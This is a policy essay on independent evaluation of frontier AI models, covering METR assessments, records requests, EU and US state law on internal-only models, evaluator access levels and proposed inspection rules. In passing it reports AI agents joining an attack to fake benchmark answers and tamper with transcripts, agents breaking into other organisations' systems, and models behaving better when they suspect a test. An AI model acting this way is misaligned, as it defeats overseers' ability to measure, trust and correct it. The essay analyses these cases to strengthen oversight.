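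The companies had no right to approve the public report, but any of them could withdraw silently before agreeing to release its information. They could also redact or anonymise non-public details, and METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

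Letting companies withdraw without disclosure can bias the results even if every published statement is true. Suppose eight companies joined such an exercise, METR found a serious problem at two of them, and those two withdrew. The report would describe six companies without a serious problem, and readers would see a rate of zero instead of 25%. Announcing the participants at the start would prevent this, because readers would notice a missing name, but it might make companies less willing to join.

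METR had more time for its study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

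METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows readers only part of the basis for the acceleration estimate. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. The published benchmark analysis gives a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. Outsiders cannot tell how far the redacted evidence narrows that range.

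METR's access allowed a check that no outsider could have made. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also thought that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

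| | Hugging Face investigation | Frontier Risk Report | Acceleration assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site | One-month assessment window | Eleven weeks at the company |
| Main evidence | Transcripts, messages and interviews | Tests of internal models and company information | Internal data and interviews |
| Company's control | Could redact non-public information | Could redact its own information or withdraw silently | Could redact non-public information |
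| What readers are told about redactions | Important ones are marked | Only those METR judged highly relevant are marked | Most of the key evidence is missing |

The acceleration assessment has the largest gaps, but METR secured the right to disclose them. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

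### What governments hold

METR needed each company's consent for all this work. A records request does not, provided that a public body holds a copy. Several governments now have records about unreleased or restricted models:

| Holder | Records | Prospects for a requester |
|---|---|---|
| White House and US Commerce Department | Rules for reviewing models before release; names of approved early users | The government withheld all 30 records it identified in October 2026 |
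| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main US testing body | Results of its reviews of models | National-security and commercial exemptions may apply |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Exempt from the state's records law |
| European Commission | Companies' answers to questions under the AI Act | Exceptions protect investigations and commercial interests |
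| UK AI Security Institute | Its own test results and transcripts | Commercial and security exemptions, usually weighed against the public interest |
| Agencies whose systems an agent has entered | Server logs and correspondence | Better, as the release of the Australian Medicare emails suggests |

The California filings deal most directly with internal-only models. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to submit them but exempts them from the California Public Records Act. The exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents, assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports by employees under the law's whistleblower rules. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. A requester could still ask how many reports the office has received or how it handles them,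 because the exemption applies to the reports themselves, but the office might rely on other exemptions to refuse.

CAISI used to publish some of its findings. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Such reports would have shown outsiders how some models behaved before release.

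### The request for the US testing framework

The executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. It also allowed selected "trusted partners" to use the model early. The White House finished the framework by the start of August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear who the trusted partners would be, or whether foreign governments could qualify.

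On 7 August, the non-profit Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies share information about software flaws. It received no documents and sued on 1 September. The government then released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

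Protect Democracy narrowed its request in mid-September. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement.

With its refusal, the government supplied an index describing each record and the legal ground for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index. One record is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority. The other 28 are emails and a letter telling AI companies which partners could use an unreleased model.

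Some of the government's grounds for withholding records look easier to contest than others. The government says it took the partners' names from confidential customer lists, and *Argus Leader* made such lists easier to withhold. A requester could still argue that the government's own choice of partners is not information it obtained from a company. The government withholds the framework partly under the national-security exemption, which covers only properly classified information. But Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) quotes an official who treated the framework as unclassified in August. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November.

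Even an index of withheld records contains some information. The emails about trusted partners begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so the government was apparently approving early users before it had finished writing the rules.

Winning the case would not show how any model behaves, because Protect Democracy asked for the rules and the participants and expressly left out the classified benchmarks. A requester interested in behaviour could ask CAISI for its own measurements. Exemption 4, for confidential business information, should not cover a score that CAISI calculated itself, since no company supplied it. CAISI could still argue that the score reveals a company's secrets, or the government could classify it. A list of the models tested, with dates and length of access, would be less sensitive and would show how much time testers had before each release.

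Such requests may also take too long to affect a release. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* describes a record backlog of federal requests and cites an average of 171 days for simple requests at the Department of Education. Protect Democracy told the court that developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months. Records that arrive half a year after a request are more useful for judging how a government handled a model than for deciding whether to use it.

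### Which lessons from outcome data carry over

An evaluator who obtains transcripts can use many of the same methods as for benefit or bail records, and sampling matters for the same reasons. OpenAI picked its first 285 transcripts because they showed signs of the attack, so they had the same defect as a list of only the applicants a fraud model flagged. The larger set is better but includes only agents that had some contact with the message board. About 58% of those agents joined the attack, which estimates how likely an agent was to join once it had found the others. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents in total, the estimated chance of any launched agent ending up in the attack would be 3.5%.

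A complete set of records includes how each run ended. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack, and Wijk and colleagues did not know why. Nobody can tell from the transcripts whether those agents would have submitted faked answers. ProPublica's COMPAS data had a similar problem with people who had not been followed for two years. Anyone calculating how often agents cheat should likewise exclude all runs that stopped too early, even those in which an agent had already cheated.

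The evaluator needs to separate versions here too, and an agent's version includes its safeguards, instructions and tools as well as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol took part without OpenAI's usual filters against cyber misuse, so its behaviour does not show what an ordinary customer's copy would do. Because a company can retrain an internal model continuously, the evaluator may also need separate rates for different weeks.

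Comparison groups are harder to find. An auditor of a fraud score can compare women with men, but the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack contained no such ready-made groups. This made it difficult to answer the seventh question, about the benchmark's contribution. Wijk and colleagues could describe how impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, but they could not measure how much less the same agents would have cheated on solvable tasks.

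OpenAI may have the data for that comparison. It ran many copies of the same model on different tasks, so comparing copies given impossible tasks with copies given solvable ones would resemble a paired test. If 10% of the first group and 1% of the second had tried to cheat, the impossible tasks would be a likely cause, unless the groups also differed in some other way. The investigators would have needed a random sample of all the runs, including those of agents that never found the message board.

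Transcripts also lack an agreed outcome like the missed court dates in bail records, since no field shows whether an agent meant to deceive. One automated search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches had put the figure at around 50%, but they used looser criteria and also counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer. An evaluator should therefore write down the definition before reading, have two people apply it separately to the same random passages, and report how often they agree. If they often disagree, it is safer to count acts that leave evidence outside the transcript, such as a login to another organisation's server.

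## Compelling access to restricted and internal-only models

METR tested unreleased models with the permission of four companies, any of which could have refused. A government's power to require such tests depends on whether the law covers models that a company never sells, what the company must hand over, and whether outsiders may test the models.

Kwon and Casper examined the EU AI Act, two state laws and a federal bill as they stood in January 2026, and found three gaps. The laws are vague about which internal uses they cover. They rely on assessments at fixed times, although internal models keep changing. They also leave most of the information with the company. The table shows the legal position in December 2026.

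| Law | Does it reach a model that is never sold? | What must the company hand over? | May outsiders test the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2026) | Probably, once staff use it for real work | A safety framework, incident reports and answers to the Commission's requests | Yes: the Commission and experts it appoints |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Yes, for large developers | Summaries of risk assessments, and incident reports | No |
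| New York's RAISE Act (in force from 1 January 2027) | Yes, if the model has a link to New York | As in California, plus a registration every two years | No |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill) | Yes on paper, but the ban that backs it up applies only to release | Code, training data and weights on request | Yes: the Department of Energy |

### Whether the law covers internal use

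The EU AI Act treats models and systems separately. A system is a model combined with other parts, such as an interface and tools, so that people can use it. The duties for systems begin when a company places a system on the market or puts it into service, which includes supplying it for the company's own use. The duties for general-purpose models begin only when a company places the model on the market, and a company that keeps its model in-house has not done so in the ordinary sense.

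One of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages that precede its articles) offers a way round this. It treats a model as on the market once the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think most internal models in real use would qualify, because a company has to connect a model to tools and servers before staff can work with it. The same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Nearly all frontier models exceed the computing threshold for systemic risk, so the recital as a whole favours covering them. However, recitals only guide the interpretation of a law, and no court has tested this reading.

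The Act also has two research exemptions. The first covers models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this applies to a model built to study deception, but not to one that helps develop the company's next product. The second covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. This is the main obstacle to applying the Act to the break-ins of summer 2026, because many of them happened during tests. The second exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. An agent's escape from a test that was meant to be isolated does not fit that definition well. A regulator therefore needs to know whether staff were already relying on the model for real work, which was part of the first question that Wijk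 and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to answer.

SB 53 avoids most of this difficulty by explicitly covering internal use. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades their oversight. They must review their assessments before they release a model or "use it extensively internally". The law does not define "extensively", so the requirement might cover a thousand employees who draft emails with a model but miss a single agent with permission to start training runs, which could do more damage.

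New York amended its RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely, and both laws use the word "extensively" without defining it. The RAISE Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so it may not cover a model that a Californian company trains and uses entirely in California.

The federal bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would cover anyone who develops advanced AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce. But it enforces its duties by barring developers who do not comply from deploying their AI, and it defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody. A company that never planned to release its model would lose little from that ban. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

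### Assessments that go out of date

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must update their reports when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gains new tools. Each signatory judges which changes are material. California and New York require summaries of internal-use risk every three months, but California's SB 53 lets a developer set another reasonable schedule if it tells the state in writing. In both states, the developer writes its own criteria for which modifications it must disclose.

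Kwon and Casper warn that a series of small changes can add up to a large one without triggering a new assessment. Suppose a company promises to reassess its model whenever an update raises its score on a hacking test by more than five percentage points. Twenty updates that each add two points would raise the score by 40 points without triggering a reassessment. The rule would work much better if the company had to compare each update with the last version it assessed, because the third update would then trigger a reassessment.

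Faster progress makes the quarterly interval less useful. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, three months of work there now bring as much improvement on well-specified tasks as six months did between March 2024 and October 2025.

### Information that only the company holds

A regulator can demand documents about a model only if it knows the model exists. Kwon and Casper describe this as circular, because the regulator cannot demand the facts that would prove a company is covered, such as how much computing power it used, until it has proved that the company is covered. New York's registration requirement identifies the developers but not their internal models.

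The EU comes closest to having a register of models. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the computing threshold for systemic risk, or after the provider learns that it will. This duty can arise before training ends. But a company that thinks the Act doesn't cover its internal model could conclude that it doesn't have to notify the Commission.

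The state laws require only summaries, not the underlying test results, and give no official the means to check them. Under the EU's Code, a provider must submit a detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market, so for an internal-only model the AI Office mainly receives a general description of the company's safety procedures. The Commission can now fine a company for misleading answers and, if the Act applies, order access to the model. These powers narrow the gap, but the Commission still has to know what to ask about. Its October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic came after the companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

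Incident reports are meant to alert regulators earlier. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and RAISE gives them 72 hours. Both shorten this to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It can also count as an incident if a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer could therefore argue that it need not report its model's break-in at another company if nobody was injured.

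Employees are the other possible source. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. RAISE has no such protection.

### The US framework and the June withdrawal

No federal law lets the government test an unreleased model against the developer's wishes. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), relies on cooperation and mainly concerns hacking ability. Under the order, agencies must develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The 30 days of voluntary access before release apply only to these models.

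This design suits restricted deployment better than internal-only deployment. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, but the 30 days count back from a planned release. If the developer plans no release, the access period never begins. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

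Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone until 1 July. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the department apparently acted because Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The department did not base its decision on formal testing or an agreed threshold.

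The legal basis was weak. US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that this rule fits chatbots poorly, because a chatbot's answers do not exist until a user asks for them, and the bureau that administers the rules has said that potential access is not a release. The government could have tried to control the model itself as a listed item, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

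Little is publicly known about what the government tested. The James Madison Institute noted that Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, access to models before release since 2024, and that other developers joined later. The early agreements did not require the government to publish its findings. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, wrote that the pause in CAISI's public reports intensified a debate over who should assess powerful models. OpenAI said it had previewed GPT-5.6's capabilities to the government before launch, but the preview may not have included independent testing. No published government evaluation explains the withdrawal of Anthropic's models or the later decisions about GPT-5.6.

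### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now sets the standard a model has to meet, helps choose who may use it early and influences when the public gets it. On 26 June, two weeks after Anthropic lost its models, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Conner concludes that developers take part because they have seen what can happen to a company that displeases the government.

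The order rules out any mandatory licence. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully create one without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Conner's claim is about how companies behave, so it can be true even if no legal duty exists. His evidence is two episodes in one summer, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. But a company deciding whether to refuse a similar request would be reckless to ignore the June withdrawal.

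For evaluators, the more important difference is that ordinary licensing produces evidence. A drug company, for example, must submit trial results, and the regulator judges them against published criteria and gives reasons that a court can review. The American framework is secret, so the government can delay a model without outsiders learning anything about how it behaves. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the framework could stop the tests Britain's AI Security Institute runs.

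NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more hopeful and calls the benchmark the scaffolding a mandatory system would need. That is fair for models approaching release, but delaying a release does not stop a company from using the model on its own code and servers. Export controls might cover some internal use involving the company's foreign employees, but they would not produce test results.

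### What an evaluator needs once admitted

The EU's Code of Practice says that outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels of access and matched them to three standards named in the Code. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

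| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries, chain of thought, versions without refusal training, filters switched off on request | Built-in instructions, tools, outline of training data, how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| 2 | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities, filters' responses | Tool settings, methods of the company's own tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
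| 3 | Activations (the values a model computes internally as it runs), gradients (how changes to the weights would affect results), direct tests of the filters | Full internal test reports, detailed training data, design of the agent software, rules on staff access | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Access to word probabilities, which begins at level 2, can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a model would choose the three tokens of a harmful reply with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, which multiply to one in 10,000 for the whole reply. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can calculate this almost immediately, whereas one who can only send queries would have a 37% chance of never seeing the reply in 10,000 attempts. This method works only for wording that the evaluator thinks to check.

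Evaluators have often received less than level 1 access. Outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. They think frontier developers could provide level 2 access now.

The levels were designed for models on their way to release. For an internal-only model, an evaluator needs some of the level 3 information from the start, especially the design of the agent software and the rules on staff access, because the danger depends on what the model can reach. A fixed period of 20 days also makes less sense for a model that the company retrains every week.

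Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that queries are no longer enough even for models on their way to release, because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3, Apollo edited the model's written reasoning. Removing passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test raised the rate of covert rule-breaking from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment supports a causal claim because Apollo changed the reasoning itself, which an evaluator who can only read outputs cannot do.

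Reading the chain of thought also does not reliably reveal whether a model suspects it is being tested. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of an early version of Mythos, it found signs that the model suspected a test in 6.5% of cases, but the model wrote this down in only 0.8%. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have access to the raw chain of thought, the activations, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. If a company can suppress a model's awareness of testing in its own evaluations, Apollo wants outsiders to have the same tool. It also proposes that outsiders get whatever access the company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that outsiders do not need it.

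Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from these rules. Methods for reading activations can also be wrong, so the 6.5% is an estimate of something nobody can observe directly. The o3 experiment is better evidence for deeper access, because it measured a change in the model's behavior. The principle of equal access is also practical, because a regulator can apply it without predicting which tools evaluators will need next year.

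### Keeping the access secure

Each kind of access creates its own security risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) mapped these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The table gives some of the paper's ratings, with a dash where it has none.

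| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Reading weights and internal activity | High | – | Medium | High |
| Changing weights or safety controls | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High |

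The ratings reflect expert judgment informed by research and known incidents, not measured frequencies. The project, which Google supported, did not consider access by regulators. Its main practical lesson is that permission to change a model deserves far more caution than permission to query it. Evaluators can fine-tune a separate copy, which the company deletes afterwards, so they never need to change the model in use.

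Hurel and colleagues recommend secure computing environments from which nobody can export files, vetting of evaluators, and login credentials that expire automatically. They also recommend that the developer and the evaluator log and review test sessions. The Commission can have this logging switched off to keep its questions secret, but then nobody could reconstruct what a dishonest evaluator did. An independent body could keep the logs encrypted and open them only if there was evidence of misuse.

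### Inspectors in reactors and banks

Other industries have had inspectors on the premises for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and Kwon and Casper note that these inspectors can see monitoring data in real time. Federal rules give them the same immediate access as regular employees and forbid the plant to announce their arrival unless the inspectors consent. In banking, federal examiners work year-round inside the largest US banks. A federal statute lets a bank show its supervisor legally privileged documents without losing the right to withhold them from others. A similar rule for AI could let a company show a regulator bias tests like Workday's, which a court kept from the plaintiffs because lawyers had directed the testing.

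Banking also shows the weakness of assessing a company only on fixed dates. In 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers moved about $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet at the end of a quarter and took them back days later. A company that reports on its internal models every three months could likewise restrict the models' permissions just before each report.

Internal models are harder to inspect than nuclear plants or banks in several ways. A nuclear plant needs a licence before it can operate and stays where it was built, so the regulator knows where to send its inspectors. An internal model needs no licence and can run in any suitable data centre. Reactor inspectors also know what to measure and which readings are dangerous, whereas there is no agreed test for whether a model would deceive its developer. A model, unlike a reactor, might also behave differently because an inspector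 is present. Bank examiners can check a loan against the borrower's own records, but an internal model may leave no records outside the company unless the company rents computing power from another firm.

Access also does not guarantee that regulators will act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. They had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time.

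### The case against compelled access

The risk of weight theft may be greater for an internal model than for a public one, because a more capable model is a more attractive target. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. That episode is a good argument against handing out copies, but not against testing through an interface. Kwon and Casper add that competition already discourages companies from spending enough on security. An inspection that checked how well a company guarded its weights could therefore reduce the risk of theft.

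Trade secrets are harder to protect because evaluators remember what they learn. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who evaluates several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A regulator could use separate teams for competing companies and bar evaluators from joining a competitor for a year or two, but this would shrink an already small pool of experts. The rules should protect methods but not findings, or a company could call evidence of dangerous behaviour a trade secret.

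Fees could ease the staff shortage. US nuclear and bank regulators charge the companies they supervise, so their budgets depend less on general taxation. A hundred evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of developing frontier models. Even with this funding, evaluators would need time to gain experience.

The most serious objection is that a government could use its access to gain control of the models. The NSA, which decides which models the US framework covers, is also an intelligence agency with its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. A presidential memorandum of 5 June tells national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Conner imagines the administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted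 partner before an election. The James Madison Institute argues that any regulatory choke point will eventually become a political tool.

Legislators can reduce this danger by separating the powers. One agency could test models but have no authority to use them for other work or to delay a release. A different body could restrict a model, but only on published grounds and subject to court review. An inspector outside both could check a log of the government's queries. These safeguards would constrain a government that generally obeys the law, but would do much less against one that does not. Leaving the present US arrangement in place would keep the same risk with fewer safeguards.

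Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation may not be invited back if they write a harsh report. A legal right of access would help if the regulator, not the company, chose and paid the evaluators. But compulsion can make people less forthcoming. The OpenAI researchers who talked to Wijk and colleagues might have said less to an official who could fine their employer. Voluntary evaluations are therefore worth keeping alongside compulsory ones.

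### The minimum a law would have to contain

A power to evaluate unreleased models needs at least four parts, starting with a duty to register them. A company should have to register a model before staff rely on it for real work or give it access to important systems. A regulator cannot easily see when that happens, so the law also needs a threshold the regulator can verify, such as the computing power used to train or run the model. Each entry should state what the model can do, what it can access, which safeguards are off and how many agents run on it, and should include a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights. The company should update the entry when changes since the last assessment add up to a significant difference. Invoices from cloud providers and protected reports from employees would help the regulator find unregistered models.

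The second part is preserving logs. Anthropic discovered a break-in by one of its models seven months after it happened, so a company should keep transcripts for at least a year, in storage that its agents cannot alter. Storage space is not a serious obstacle, since ten million tasks a month at 220,000 tokens each would produce about nine terabytes of text, which would fit on one large hard drive. Protecting personal data and customers' secrets is a better reason for limits, but the law could do that by restricting who may read the logs. The company should also keep retired models in a form it can run again, so that evaluators can still test them.

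Evaluators should have a right to query an internal model without first proving that something has gone wrong, because there may be no warning before the model causes harm. They should be able to test the version staff use, with the same tools and permissions, in a copy of the company's environment that is cut off from real systems. They need enough time and queries to look for rare behaviour, and access to the model's internals where the company's own testers have it. The regulator should be able to start some tests without notice.

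The last part is a set of publication rules. The regulator should announce each evaluation when it begins, so that a company cannot suppress an unfavourable one. It should publish the findings by a fixed deadline and state which version the evaluators tested and what access they had. A company could ask for the removal of a specific detail that would help attackers or competitors, but someone other than the company should decide, and the report should mark every removal and give the reason. If the dispute is still open at the deadline, the regulator should publish the rest of the report on time.
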